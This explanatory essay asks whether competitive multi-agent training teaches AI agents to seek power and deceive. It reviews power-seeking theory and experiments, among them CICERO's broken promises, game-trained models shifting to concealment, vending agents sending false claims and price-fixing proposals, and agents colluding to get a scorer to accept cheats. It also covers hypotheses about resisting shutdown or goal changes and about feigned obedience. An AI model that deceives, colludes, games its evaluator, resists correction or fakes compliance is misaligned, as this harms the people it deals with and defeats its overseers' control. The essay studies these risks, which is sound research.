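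He also warned against inferring an agent's motives from whatever would maximise its reward. In a stylised sense, breeding rewards dogs for taking over the world, presumably because a dog that did so could have unlimited offspring. Nobody worries about this, because in practice breeding pushes dogs' motives in other directions. Similarly, even if deception would win more games, that does not show that training will find it or that the agent will come to value it.

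Evolution may also have relied on general drives such as hunger because DNA can store only a limited amount of information. A large network can store many separate responses, and training can reward each one directly. That makes narrow habits more likely in a game like hide-and-seek, where the same few objects appear in every episode.

But it is less reassuring if researchers succeed in building richer worlds, as XLand's designers tried to do. If variety makes an agent's skills more general, it may also make the agent's motives more general. An agent that benefited from disabling rivals in thousands of different games would be under more pressure to learn a general rule about rivals than one that had played only hide-and-seek.

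### How an agent might acquire goals of its own

Ngo distinguishes an agent's design objectives, the things people select it to do well, from the goals the agent itself wants to achieve. An insect contributes to a complicated colony without understanding it. He thinks OpenAI Five and AlphaStar probably also played well without understanding what winning was or how their actions would lead to it.

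He describes six traits that make an agent more goal-directed. Each is a matter of degree.

| Trait | What the agent does | How an agent can lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | A physics model represents everything except itself |
| Planning | Considers many sequences of actions, including long ones | A question-answerer considers only ways to split up a question |
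| Consequentialism | Chooses plans by their outcomes | A person keeps to a rule whatever the outcome |
| Scale | Takes distant and long-term effects into account | An agent cares only about small, nearby events |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards one plan | A person has conflicting goals |
| Flexibility | Changes its plan when circumstances change | An animal repeats a routine that no longer works |

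Ngo argues that training has to select for these abilities, which do not simply come with intelligence. A model trained to answer questions might become extremely knowledgeable without acquiring them. In a complex three-dimensional world, an agent that plans further ahead generally does better. Training against opponents should strengthen this selection for planning, since it also rewards changing a plan when an opponent interferes with it.

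An agent trained through competition might want power as a means to some other goal or for its own sake. Ngo observes that the two motives are hard to separate even in people, because evolution gave us both a drive towards power and the ability to work out that power is useful. Competitive training could produce either motive, but the argument that it selects for power-seeking is mostly about wanting power for its own sake.

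Ngo thinks of goals as built from the agent's concepts, so a goal may broaden as the concepts do. An agent that has always earned reward for accumulating resources might come to want as many resources as possible. OpenAI Five was rewarded in a way that could lead to this, although it probably lacked most of the abilities in the table.

The same training could also produce a much more modest goal. Suppose an agent earns reward for solving mathematics problems and never has an opportunity to seize computers during training. In a reply to a comment on his essay, Ngo asked whether such an agent has acquired the goal of solving problems by any means possible or of solving them by thinking. Both goals would have earned the same reward, so the reward can't be used to tell which one the agent acquired.

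### From rivals to people

The argument applies to people only if an agent treats them as it treated its rivals in training. Ngo suggests that an agent trained in a simulation might transfer its attitudes to the corresponding things in the real world. He compares it to a person who discovers that their life has been a simulation and still wants good food and close relationships after leaving it.

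However, people may resemble an agent's teammates more than its opponents, or may resemble neither. OpenAI Five played both against and alongside people, so how it treated them depended on which side they were on. This is only weak evidence against a general hostility towards people, because the agent observed the game's characters and never had to distinguish them from the people controlling them.

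Goals can also remain tied to a context. In the same exchange, Ngo gives the example of someone who wants a coffee. Ordering ten would slightly raise the chance of getting at least one, but most people never consider it because they are thinking about getting a coffee, not maximising a probability. An agent might similarly want to beat its opponent in a match without wanting to defeat anyone outside it.

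However, a drive can be dangerous without a grand plan behind it. Ngo notes that humanity took over the world without anyone planning it across centuries, because many individuals each expanded their influence a little. He expects that competition within a group of AI systems could make the group less coherent and its members more inclined to seek influence in the short term. The selection argument therefore doesn't require agents that intend to rule the world, but it does require a motive that extends beyond the game, which competition doesn't guarantee.

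### Drives that need no rivals

Omohundro's case for power-seeking does not depend on competitive training. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible. He concludes that without built-in social goals, it would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". The robot would have a reason to acquire computing power, which would improve its play, and money, which would pay for books and tutors. It would also have a reason to stop people from unplugging it, because it would then win no more games, and to resist having checkers added to its goal, because it would then play less chess.

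Omohundro calls these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which is a broader sense of the word than the psychological one. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of filling out income tax forms every year, which is a drive in this sense even though people feel no urge to do it. The chess robot wants computing power only because it helps with chess, whereas the selection argument is about agents that would keep wanting power even when it no longer served another goal.

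The argument assumes a rational agent with a goal that extends over the whole future. Ngo objects that the framework behind it, in which agents maximise the expected value of a utility function, is so broad that almost any behaviour fits. A robot that lets people unplug it also maximises some utility function. To predict what a trained agent will do, one still has to know what kind of goal training gave it.

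### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the chess robot with a proof. They consider a Markov decision process, an environment with a fixed set of states in which the agent's present state and action determine the chances of what comes next. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

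$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from some distribution, $V^*_R$ is the most reward an agent starting in state $s$ can get from $R$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The formula leaves out the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can't influence, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing simply because later rewards count for more.

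Suppose that every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end can only get that state's reward, so its power is 1/2, the average reward. If it can either stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there, it can choose the better of two rewards, which is 2/3 on average. With three such choices the average is 3/4, so power in this sense grows with the number of options.

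The theorem's claim about what agents "tend to" do comes from counting reward functions. In a simplified Pac-Man game, the player can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings in every possible order:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
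| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Going right is best in four of the six cases. If there were 99 ways to survive, death would be best in only one case out of a hundred. Turner and colleagues prove that this imbalance appears wherever the options on one side contain a copy of those on the other, and that many environments in which an agent can be shut down have this structure. In those environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open.

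The proof does not assume rivals, aggression or human-like instincts. It also does not establish what trained agents will do, partly because designers do not choose rewards at random. A comment on Ngo's essay relates this to Ben Garfinkel's objection that showing most possible agents would behave badly does not show that people are likely to build one of them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that such results describe tendencies across many goals, not facts about a particular agent, though it still counts them as proof of power-seeking in the settings they cover.

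The theorem also covers only optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues left learned policies to future work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed this assumption. It requires only that a decision-making procedure be retargetable, which roughly means that whenever its settings make it choose the smaller set of outcomes, rearranging those settings makes it choose the larger set instead. Many training processes may meet this condition, since engineers can direct them towards different goals by changing the reward.

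The condition is so general that it also covers a program that picks one of Pac-Man's three endings at random, which survives two times out of three. This program seeks power in the technical sense without being disposed to pursue anything. We can therefore learn something from the result about how often certain behaviour will occur across different settings, but very little about drives.

Turner and Tadepalli also caution that reward changes a network's parameters without necessarily becoming the network's goal. A proof about the best policy for a given reward therefore would not show what goal a network learns from training on that reward. The theorem is also harder to apply to multi-agent training, because it assumes fixed rules for what follows each action, while each agent's environment changes as its rivals learn.

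### What competition could add

If agents with ambitious goals would seek power anyway, competitive training might matter mainly because it makes them better at pursuing goals. Omohundro, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, wasting its resources, and others can exploit it. Rivals therefore push an agent towards consistent preferences.

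Omohundro himself says this pressure works only on weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting. Self-play, for example, left a weakness in KataGo. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, but that again depends on their own reasoning, not on competition.

Competition might also change the order in which AI systems acquire abilities. In his interview with Filan, Ngo said that humans evolved in an environment that made them especially good at expanding into new areas, gathering resources and fighting, but that they are much less specialised in mathematics or research. He hopes that AI systems will surpass people at the useful and least worrying tasks before they surpass them at seeking power. Training agents from the start to fight over territory and resources would make that order less likely, even if the agents never came to value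 either.

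## What experiments show about competition and learned drives

If the selection argument is right, competing agents will learn to disable and mislead their rivals, and these behaviours will become drives that persist in new situations. Researchers have tested the first prediction much more often than the second.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) examined whether scarcity makes learning agents aggressive. In their game Gathering, which works like the orchard example, two agents earn 1 point for each apple they pick. An agent hit twice by the other's beam leaves the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

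The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often where apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less where apples were plentiful and removal was brief. These differences mostly appeared early, and when further training changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more.

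Agents that gave more weight to later rewards attacked more, because attacking brings a reward only after a delay. But even these agents did not learn to attack when apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, as the orchard calculation predicts.

In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance earns a reward, and each earns more if both are there. Wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture or the reward distance was larger. Some pairs found each other first and then went hunting, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

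Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the agents' neural networks and found that larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. The likely reason is that a larger network makes it easier to learn the harder of two profitable behaviours. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is harder than chasing prey alone. Whether extra capacity makes agents more aggressive therefore depends on what the environment rewards.

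Leibo and colleagues ran their agents only in these two games. They matched aggressive policies with peaceful ones at various levels of scarcity to calculate payoffs. In most of the Gathering conditions that were social dilemmas, the payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both attack than if neither does. The matches were not designed to show whether an agent trained when apples are scarce keeps firing when they are plentiful, which would have been a first step towards finding a drive. The researchers interpret their agents as a model of behaviour that arises "by habit", not by deliberation.

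### Bluffing in poker

In 2019 Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat professional players at six-player Texas hold'em. It bluffed, and it had learned its basic strategy by self-play.

Kuhn poker, the three-card game that language models also learned by self-play, is simple enough that we can calculate how often a good player should bluff. Each player puts in 1 chip and receives one card, which is a jack, a queen or a king. Suppose the first player holds the queen and does not bet. The second player is equally likely to hold the king or the jack, and may now bet 1 chip. The second player always bets with the king, and bets with the jack, as a bluff, with probability $b$.

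If the first player calls the bet, they win 3 chips against a jack (the 2 already in the pot and the 1 just bet) and lose 1 against a king. On average, calling earns

$$\frac{3b - 1}{1+b}$$

chips more than folding. If $b$ is above one third, the first player should always call, and bluffing loses money. If $b$ is below one third, the first player should always fold, and the king earns less than it could. At equilibrium, the second player therefore bluffs with exactly one jack in three.

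Training in poker selects for a particular frequency of bluffing. An agent with a general drive to deceive would bluff more often, and a good opponent would take its chips. Bluffing at the selected frequency is therefore better evidence of a well-tuned policy than of a disposition to mislead. Nobody could test Pluribus's bluffing outside poker, because poker moves were the only actions it could take.

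### CICERO's promises

Deception in Diplomacy looks more like human deception because it takes place in conversation. Seven players, each representing a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and then all move their armies at once. The rules don't require them to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta presented CICERO, which combined a language model for negotiating with a separate program for planning moves and played at the level of strong human players.

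Meta said it had built CICERO to be largely honest and helpful to the people it spoke to, with messages that matched the moves it was planning. Critics, including the AI safety researcher Peter Park and his co-authors, pointed to games in which it had misled people. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea, then told England it would help defend the North Sea.

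Part of the disagreement is about what honesty requires. A message can match CICERO's plan when CICERO sends it and still turn out to be false, because CICERO makes a new plan every turn and isn't bound by earlier promises. This could explain many broken agreements, but it doesn't explain the North Sea case well, because CICERO had already agreed with Germany before it sent the message.

CICERO is also weak evidence about what competition does by itself, since it learned to negotiate from records of human games, and people lie in Diplomacy. It acted only within the game, so no one could look for a drive in its behavior elsewhere. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) judges that the trained system would need substantial re-engineering to work anywhere else, but that developers could use the method to build agents that withhold information strategically in any kind of conversation.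 The paper reaches a similar conclusion about a language model trained to play Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and both conclusions are risk assessments rather than experimental results.

### Moloch's Bargain

Language models can act in many settings, so researchers can look for effects of competition in something closer to ordinary work. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win customers, votes and attention. The training for the sales task goes like this:

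1. The model reads the description of a real product and writes two sales pitches for it.
2. Twenty simulated customers, played by another language model with different biographies, say what they think of the pitches and choose one.
3. Training makes the model more likely to produce the pitch that the majority chose, along with the reasoning that led to it.

For elections, the model wrote campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and for social media it wrote posts about news articles. A second version of the training also taught the model to predict what the audience would think. A separate language model then checked the messages for misrepresentation, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour.

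El and Zou's summary pairs each gain with a cost:

| Task | Gain | Increase in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing: 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% | Disinformation: 22.3%; populist rhetoric: 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% | Disinformation: 188.6%; encouragement of harm: 16.3% |

The gains are the percentage points above 50 that the trained model scored when the audience chose between it and the untrained model. The increases in harm are relative, and some start from low rates. Disinformation appeared in 1.66 per cent of Qwen's social media posts before training and 4.79 per cent afterwards, or about 17 and 49 posts out of 1,024. This increase is large, and it remained when the checking model reviewed the posts three times.

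The sales figure is much weaker. Llama's misleading pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, about three more pitches in 1,024. In two of three checks, the trained and untrained models had the same number, 26, so the increase comes entirely from the third. The 6.3 per cent gain in sales also comes from the other version of the training, in which misleading pitches rose by 5.7 per cent. Only the social media row describes a single trained model. In elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the two increases in harm come from Qwen.

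Training increased harm in nine of ten cases across both models and all five kinds of harm. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers and voters defined by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, populism again rose, by an average of 19 per cent, as did misrepresentation, by 18 per cent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

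The results support the claim that training a model to please an audience can make it less truthful, even when its instructions tell it to stick to the facts. They do not isolate the effect of competition, because both pitches come from one model and no rival learns to beat that model's pitches. If a single customer instead scored each pitch separately for persuasiveness, and training kept the higher-scoring one, the model would learn from the same pitches. The rival pitch serves to measure persuasiveness, and misleading the customer affects the rival only by winning the sale.

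Researchers could separate the two explanations by training one model on scores for individual messages and another against an opponent that also learns. If only the second became more deceptive, competition would be the cause. El and Zou compare an untrained model with models trained in two ways, but both ways use the audience's choice between two messages, so the comparison can't separate the explanations.

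Their tests used new products, candidates and articles but the same three tasks. They also showed sales pitches to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the trained model had become more persuasive to people as well as to simulated customers. The comparisons did not test whether the model would deceive anyone when it had nothing to sell.

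### Training on games of hidden roles

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, did test their models beyond the training tasks. They used games in which a hidden minority tries to avoid discovery. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves know each other and secretly kill a player every night. By day, everyone talks and votes to execute a suspect. One of the four villagers, the Seer, learns each night whether a particular player is a werewolf.

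Qwen3-4B first learned to imitate the winners of games between stronger models. It then played Werewolves and two similar games against Gemma-3-27B, a larger model that did not learn, and earned reward only from the result. Its win rate in these games rose from 33 per cent before any training to 57 per cent after imitation and 81 per cent after 180 rounds of reinforcement learning. In three games it had not trained on, its win rate was 39 per cent before training, 40 per cent after imitation and 54 per cent after reinforcement learning.

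To test whether deception carried over, the researchers used AI-LieDar, a set of 290 conversations in which an assistant has an incentive to hide bad news. In one, a salesperson's product has a faulty zipper. The table gives percentages of the hidden players' speeches for the games and percentages of conversations for AI-LieDar.

| Behaviour | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 rounds | After 240 rounds |
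|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games: accuses a player it knows to be innocent | 17 | 22 | 34 | 40 |
| Games: states a known falsehood | 20 | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| AI-LieDar: outright falsehood | 62 | 47 | 40 | 31 |
| AI-LieDar: concealing or evading | 22 | 27 | 39 | 45 |
| AI-LieDar: truthful | 16 | 26 | 21 | 24 |

In the games, hidden players learned through reinforcement learning to make accusations nobody could check and to avoid factual claims somebody could refute. In the conversations, the model similarly shifted from outright falsehoods to concealment. The share of truthful conversations did not change significantly from its level after imitation.

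The model did not become less truthful, which is evidence against a growing drive to deceive. But its habit of deceiving by avoiding the subject did carry over to conversations with no teams, votes or hidden roles, whereas the hide-and-seek agents' skill at building shelters transferred less well. This is a problem in practice because a customer can check a false statement about a zipper more easily than notice that the assistant has avoided the subject. The comparison did not include a model given the same amount of reinforcement learning on games without deception, so the games may not be the only cause.

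Other results suggest that the model had learned narrow habits. Reinforcement learning raised its win rate on the hidden side from 52 to 74 per cent against Gemma, but left it at 37.5 per cent against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent it had never met. Cooperation generalised better than deception in this experiment. On the majority side, where players benefit from sharing information and voting together, the training worked almost as well against the new opponent, raising the win rate from 41 to 57 per cent. After 60 more rounds of training, the model won 27 of 60 games as the spies in Resistance, a game unfamiliar to it, down from 52.

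Gemma stayed the same throughout training, so this was not an autocurriculum. He and colleagues also tried self-play, with one model controlling both teams. That model improved about as fast at first, despite never playing against Gemma, but it collapsed after about 90 rounds, when its replies began running to the length limit.

A reward based only on winning or losing may not be enough to teach models these games. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports training models on six such games with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In Werewolf, the average reward rose as high as 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, where hidden traitors sabotage missions, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. Results were better in Secret Hitler, whose elections and policies give players clearer evidence about each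 other. As in Capture the Flag, the final result alone gives a model little to learn from, and in these games the result also depends on what the other players say and how they vote. The models in He and colleagues' experiment had first imitated strong players, which may be why they learned more from the same kind of reward.

Zhang and colleagues got clearer improvements when they rewarded particular abilities. One model's accuracy at working out who was on which team in Avalon rose from about 55 to 78 per cent. Models also learned to steer other players' votes when they were rewarded for doing so. The researchers measured these abilities within the games, so the results do not show whether a model trained to steer votes would try to manipulate people elsewhere. The results do weaken an early step in the selection argument. Deception may help a player win, but training only on the game's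 outcome doesn't always produce it, and designers are more likely to get it if they reward influence directly.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) offers the strongest evidence in the other direction. Its bidding agents, built on commercial and open language models, revised their strategies with winning as the only aim, and they drifted towards deception. On one measure of deceptiveness, agents using Gemini rose to 0.82, and agents using Qwen matched them. Agents could also win honestly if researchers directed them to, but honest strategies had to be adapted to each situation, while deceptive ones carried over well to other competitive settings. An agent that deceives rivals in several markets has a broader habit than a Werewolf player that can fool only Gemma, but the result doesn't show how it would treat a colleague or a supervisor.

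### Rival vending machines

Competition can also bring out misconduct in models that nobody has trained to compete. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the company Andon Labs, about four language models each manage a vending-machine business at the same location for a year. They start with $500, pay $2 a day, set their own prices and can email each other. They are instructed to run the business profitably, with no mention of honest or dishonest conduct.

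*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined 2,583 of these emails, written by 13 leading models. Li, Acquisti and colleagues counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. In one such email, a model running a business under the name Charlie Downs invited a competitor to agree on prices, including $3.00 for water. A program checked factual claims against the simulator's records, so the count did not depend only on another model's judgement.

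Of the emails, 12.6 per cent were misaligned, most often because they contained a false claim. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock, and 1.65 times as high when it was replying to a misaligned email. For an email with an average chance of misconduct, either condition would raise that chance from about 13 to 19 per cent. More capable models were not more likely to write misaligned emails, and Li and colleagues found no evidence that stronger models took particular advantage of weaker ones.

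The link with low stock resembles the effect of scarce apples in Gathering, but the explanation differs. Gathering's agents learned to attack over millions of steps, while these models responded to the situation with whatever dispositions their earlier training had given them. The emails are therefore evidence of how existing models behave under pressure, not of how competitive training changes them. They also do not establish that the rivals caused the misconduct, because the researchers compared the models with and without competitors only by profit. A model working alone might also mislead its suppliers when its shelves are empty.

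### Misconduct without a rival

A model can acquire bad dispositions without an opponent. If developers train a language model further on a narrow set of harmful examples, it may also begin to give harmful answers to questions on other subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this spread is fairly predictable. They measured how far each test question was from the training examples in the original model's internal representation. The trained model's answers were more harmful on questions closer to those examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of models and training data. They found no general direction of misalignment that transferred from one model to another, and they concluded that the effect differs fundamentally from a change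 of persona.

These tests did go beyond the training examples, and they bear on whether habits become drives. Misconduct learned in one setting can spread to others, but it is strongest in settings that resemble the original. A model trained to deceive opponents in a game might therefore be most likely to deceive people in conversations that resemble the game. The finding also complicates future tests of the effects of competition. If a model trained to win customers later lied about something unrelated, the cause might be that it had learned to write misleading pitches, whether or not it had written them to beat a rival.

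The most serious recent case of misconduct by AI agents involved cooperation. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated with one another during an evaluation, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents outside researchers' findings on the agents' motives. METR, which evaluates AI systems, thought the main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary that the agents worked together for days to get the scorer to accept cheats.

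This was reward hacking on a large scale, and the agents had no opponent to defeat. A reader of another investigator's account, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator had become useful ways to do it. If so, the agents were more like Omohundro's chess robot than like an agent that wants to dominate others.

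The incident shows that agents without a drive to compete can still cause harm outside their assigned task. It does not rule out that competitive training would add such a drive, because it was an accident and nobody ran the same evaluation with agents that differed only in whether they had trained against rivals.

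## Shaping motivations through the design of multi-agent environments

If training environments give agents drives, designers might be able to build environments that give them better ones. Richard Ngo explored this idea in *Shaping safer goals*, a sequence of essays he began in 2020 and describes as "speculative brainstorming".

The essay *Multi-agent safety* argues that an agent's motives may have little to do with its reward function. Suppose agents compete for virtual food and earn reward for gathering it. To get more, they might learn the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate, or form coalitions. The designers would care far more about these abilities than about the food, but the reward function doesn't specify them. Agents could acquire motives in the same way, especially ones that help in almost any situation, such as a desire to amass resources.

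Later training may not remove such a motive. Ngo imagines taking an agent that wants resources and training it to run a company without hoarding anything for itself. The agent could give up its old goal, or it could infer that obeying for now is the best way to acquire more later, in which case it would look like an equally good chief executive. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely, because it takes only one extra inference, while giving up the goal means undoing something that training reinforced for a very long time. He therefore wants to shape motives during the long first phase of training. Judging each action as good or bad won't do that, since it is unclear what good behaviour would mean in a world of food gatherers.

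### Making altruism pay

Ngo's main example of how an environment can shape motives is the evolution of altruism in humans. Suppose that helping costs the helper 1 unit and gives its partner 3. If altruists meet other altruists with probability $p$, and selfish agents meet altruists with probability $q$, an altruist averages $3p-1$ and a selfish agent averages $3q$. Altruism pays when

$$p - q > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

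With random pairing, $p$ equals $q$ and altruists lose. They do better only if they find each other often enough, which biologists call assortment. People do this by recognising relatives, watching how others behave, sending signals that are hard to fake, telling others what they have seen, and choosing whom to deal with.

A designer could vary all of these. Ngo thinks humans would have become much more altruistic if they could have observed each other's brains directly, or had often needed to cooperate with other species. But he offers these as illustrations and doubts that such changes would be reliable enough to make an AI system safe.

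It would be easier to make each agent's reward depend on the rewards of others, as OpenAI did with the "team spirit" setting in Dota 2. Ngo worries that agents which share rewards still benefit from acquiring resources, and so might come to want resources for their own sake. He would prefer agents whose only goal is to fulfil the goals of others.

### Training agents to follow instructions

To get closer to that, Ngo proposes splitting each task between a planner and a worker. Suppose the task is to build a bridge to a particular design:

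1. The planner receives the design, which is too complicated for it to build alone.
2. The worker earns the same reward as the planner but never sees the design. It receives only short commands and feedback.
3. The planner's instructions and reward change during the episode, so the worker has to keep listening.
4. Each worker trains with many planners on many kinds of task, so that it doesn't learn to obey just one of them.

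A worker that hoards stones might do well on some tasks. Ngo hopes that if the tasks are varied enough, any worker with a goal like this will do worse on some of them than a worker that simply follows the planner. He suggests reinforcing this by letting workers see little of their surroundings, making most knowledge available only from other agents, and choosing tasks that need large-scale coordination.

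A worker might learn to obey other programs but not people, who are very different from any planner it has met. Ngo therefore also wants people to give instructions inside the simulated world, with large rewards for following them. These instructions should often conflict with what the agent already wants, as when a person tells a hoarder to give its food away, because otherwise the agent could earn the reward by following its old motive. Ngo wants the agent to follow the spirit of an instruction and not just its wording.

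Commenters on the essay doubted that training would produce this. If a program rewards agents for leaving the ground when told to jump, they may learn to jump off cliffs. Agents may also obey because they expect to die otherwise, and stop obeying once they leave the simulation. One commenter pointed out that in a population that obeys a voice from the sky, an agent can benefit by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Training would then favour agents that distrust any instruction in an unfamiliar form, which could include most instructions people give outside the simulation.

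Another commenter applied Ngo's argument about the chief executive to Ngo's own proposal: an agent that already wants resources may learn to follow instructions because doing so helps it get them. Ngo accepted the concern but hoped that timing would make a large difference, since designers could introduce instructions perhaps 20 per cent of the way through training instead of 99 per cent. Introducing them earlier helps only if harmful motives form later, and the desire for resources may well form first because it is useful from the beginning.

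### Self-domestication

Leibo and colleagues' self-domestication loop relies on the agents themselves to discourage aggression:

1. Members of a group punish or expel its most aggressive individuals.
2. Aggression becomes less profitable, and the members grow more tolerant of each other.
3. Tolerant individuals can spend more time together, so they communicate better.
4. Better communication lets them agree on whom to punish and act together. Punishment becomes more effective, and the loop starts again.

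Communication matters because punishing an aggressor alone is dangerous. If subduing one takes 10 units of effort in total, a lone punisher must exert all 10, while each member of a coordinated group of ten exerts 1.

In a simulation, designers would have to use lost reward or population-based training instead of natural selection. Both methods penalise only the aggression that the group detects, so an agent might learn to attack when nobody is watching. Similarly, the language models in hidden-role games learned to evade questions instead of lying. The loop also gives a group no reason to be gentle with outsiders, and people would be outsiders to simulated agents.

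### A penalty for inequality

Designers can also build a social motive into the reward. Edward Hughes and others did this in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), using a formula from economics. For two agents with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the first agent's adjusted reward is

$$u_1 = r_1 - \alpha\max(r_2-r_1,0) - \beta\max(r_1-r_2,0)$$

The weight $\alpha$ penalises having less than the other agent, which resembles envy, and $\beta$ penalises having more, which resembles guilt. Suppose that two herders each decide whether to hold back or overgraze, and set $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$:

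| Herder 1 | Herder 2 | Rewards before | Rewards after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Overgrazes | Holds back | 4, 0 | 2, −4 |
| Holds back | Overgrazes | 0, 4 | −4, 2 |
| Overgrazes | Overgrazes | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Before the penalty, a herder earns more by overgrazing whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other overgrazes. After the penalty, a herder whose neighbour holds back earns 3 by also holding back and 2 by overgrazing. But if the neighbour overgrazes, holding back now earns 5 units less than overgrazing, where before it earned 1 less. The penalty therefore removes the temptation to exploit a cooperative neighbour but gives herders more reason to fear an uncooperative one.

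If the neighbour holds back with probability $p$, holding back is worth $3p-4(1-p)$ and overgrazing is worth $2p+(1-p)$, so a herder should hold back only when $p$ is above 5/6. With guilt alone ($\alpha=0$), the threshold falls to 1/2. Envy makes cooperation harder in this game because a herder who falls behind can do nothing about it.

In Harvest, a game used by Hughes and colleagues, apples grow back more slowly as a patch empties, and never grow back once agents have stripped it bare. Agents could fine each other by giving up a little of their own reward. Envy helped in this game because it led agents to fine those who took too much. This gave each punisher its own reason to act, which is one way around the second-order free-rider problem. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. Guilt helped in this game by making agents with more apples than the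 others more likely to clean.

Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games, so these motives can sustain cooperation. But the researchers wrote the motives into the reward by hand, and the experiment doesn't show that an environment would produce them. Guilt also leaves an agent open to exploitation, since a selfish partner can keep collecting apples while the guilty agent cleans the river.

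### Anticipating what the other agent will learn

Another method leaves the rewards alone and changes how agents learn. Foerster, Chen and others introduced it in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), usually shortened to LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters $\theta_1$ to raise its expected return $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$, treating the other agent's parameters $\theta_2$ as fixed. A LOLA learner expects the other agent to take a learning step of size $\eta$, and raises

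$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\ \theta_2+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big)$$

Suppose the herders play many rounds with the original rewards. If herder 1 always overgrazes, herder 2 learns to overgraze too, and both earn 1 a round. If herder 1 instead copies herder 2's previous move, herder 2 can earn 3 a round by holding back, or 4 once and then 1 a round by overgrazing, so it has a reason to learn to hold back. LOLA accounts for this effect on herder 2's learning when it updates herder 1's policy, whereas ordinary learning ignores it.

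In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents learned to copy each other's moves and mostly cooperated, while pairs of ordinary learners mostly defected. However, a LOLA agent paired with an ordinary learner earned more than its partner. An agent can use its influence over what others learn to exploit them as well as to cooperate with them.

Researchers have since applied related methods to language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and others found that ordinary reinforcement learning in social dilemmas made initially cooperative models opportunistic. Training with a successor to LOLA produced models that cooperated more and were still hard for greedy opponents to exploit. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi instead rewarded a small model for following moral rules in the repeated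 prisoner's dilemma. Some of the strategies it learned carried over to other games defined by payoff tables, but these games are similar to the one it trained on, so the result doesn't show how such a model would treat a customer or a colleague.

### Testing agents with strangers

Agents that cooperate with their training partners may have learned only how to work with those partners. Ngo proposed a standard safety test that places agents in new simulated environments with AI systems they have never encountered. In 2021, Leibo and others presented DeepMind's Melting Pot, a test suite built on the same principle but designed to measure generalisation rather than safety.

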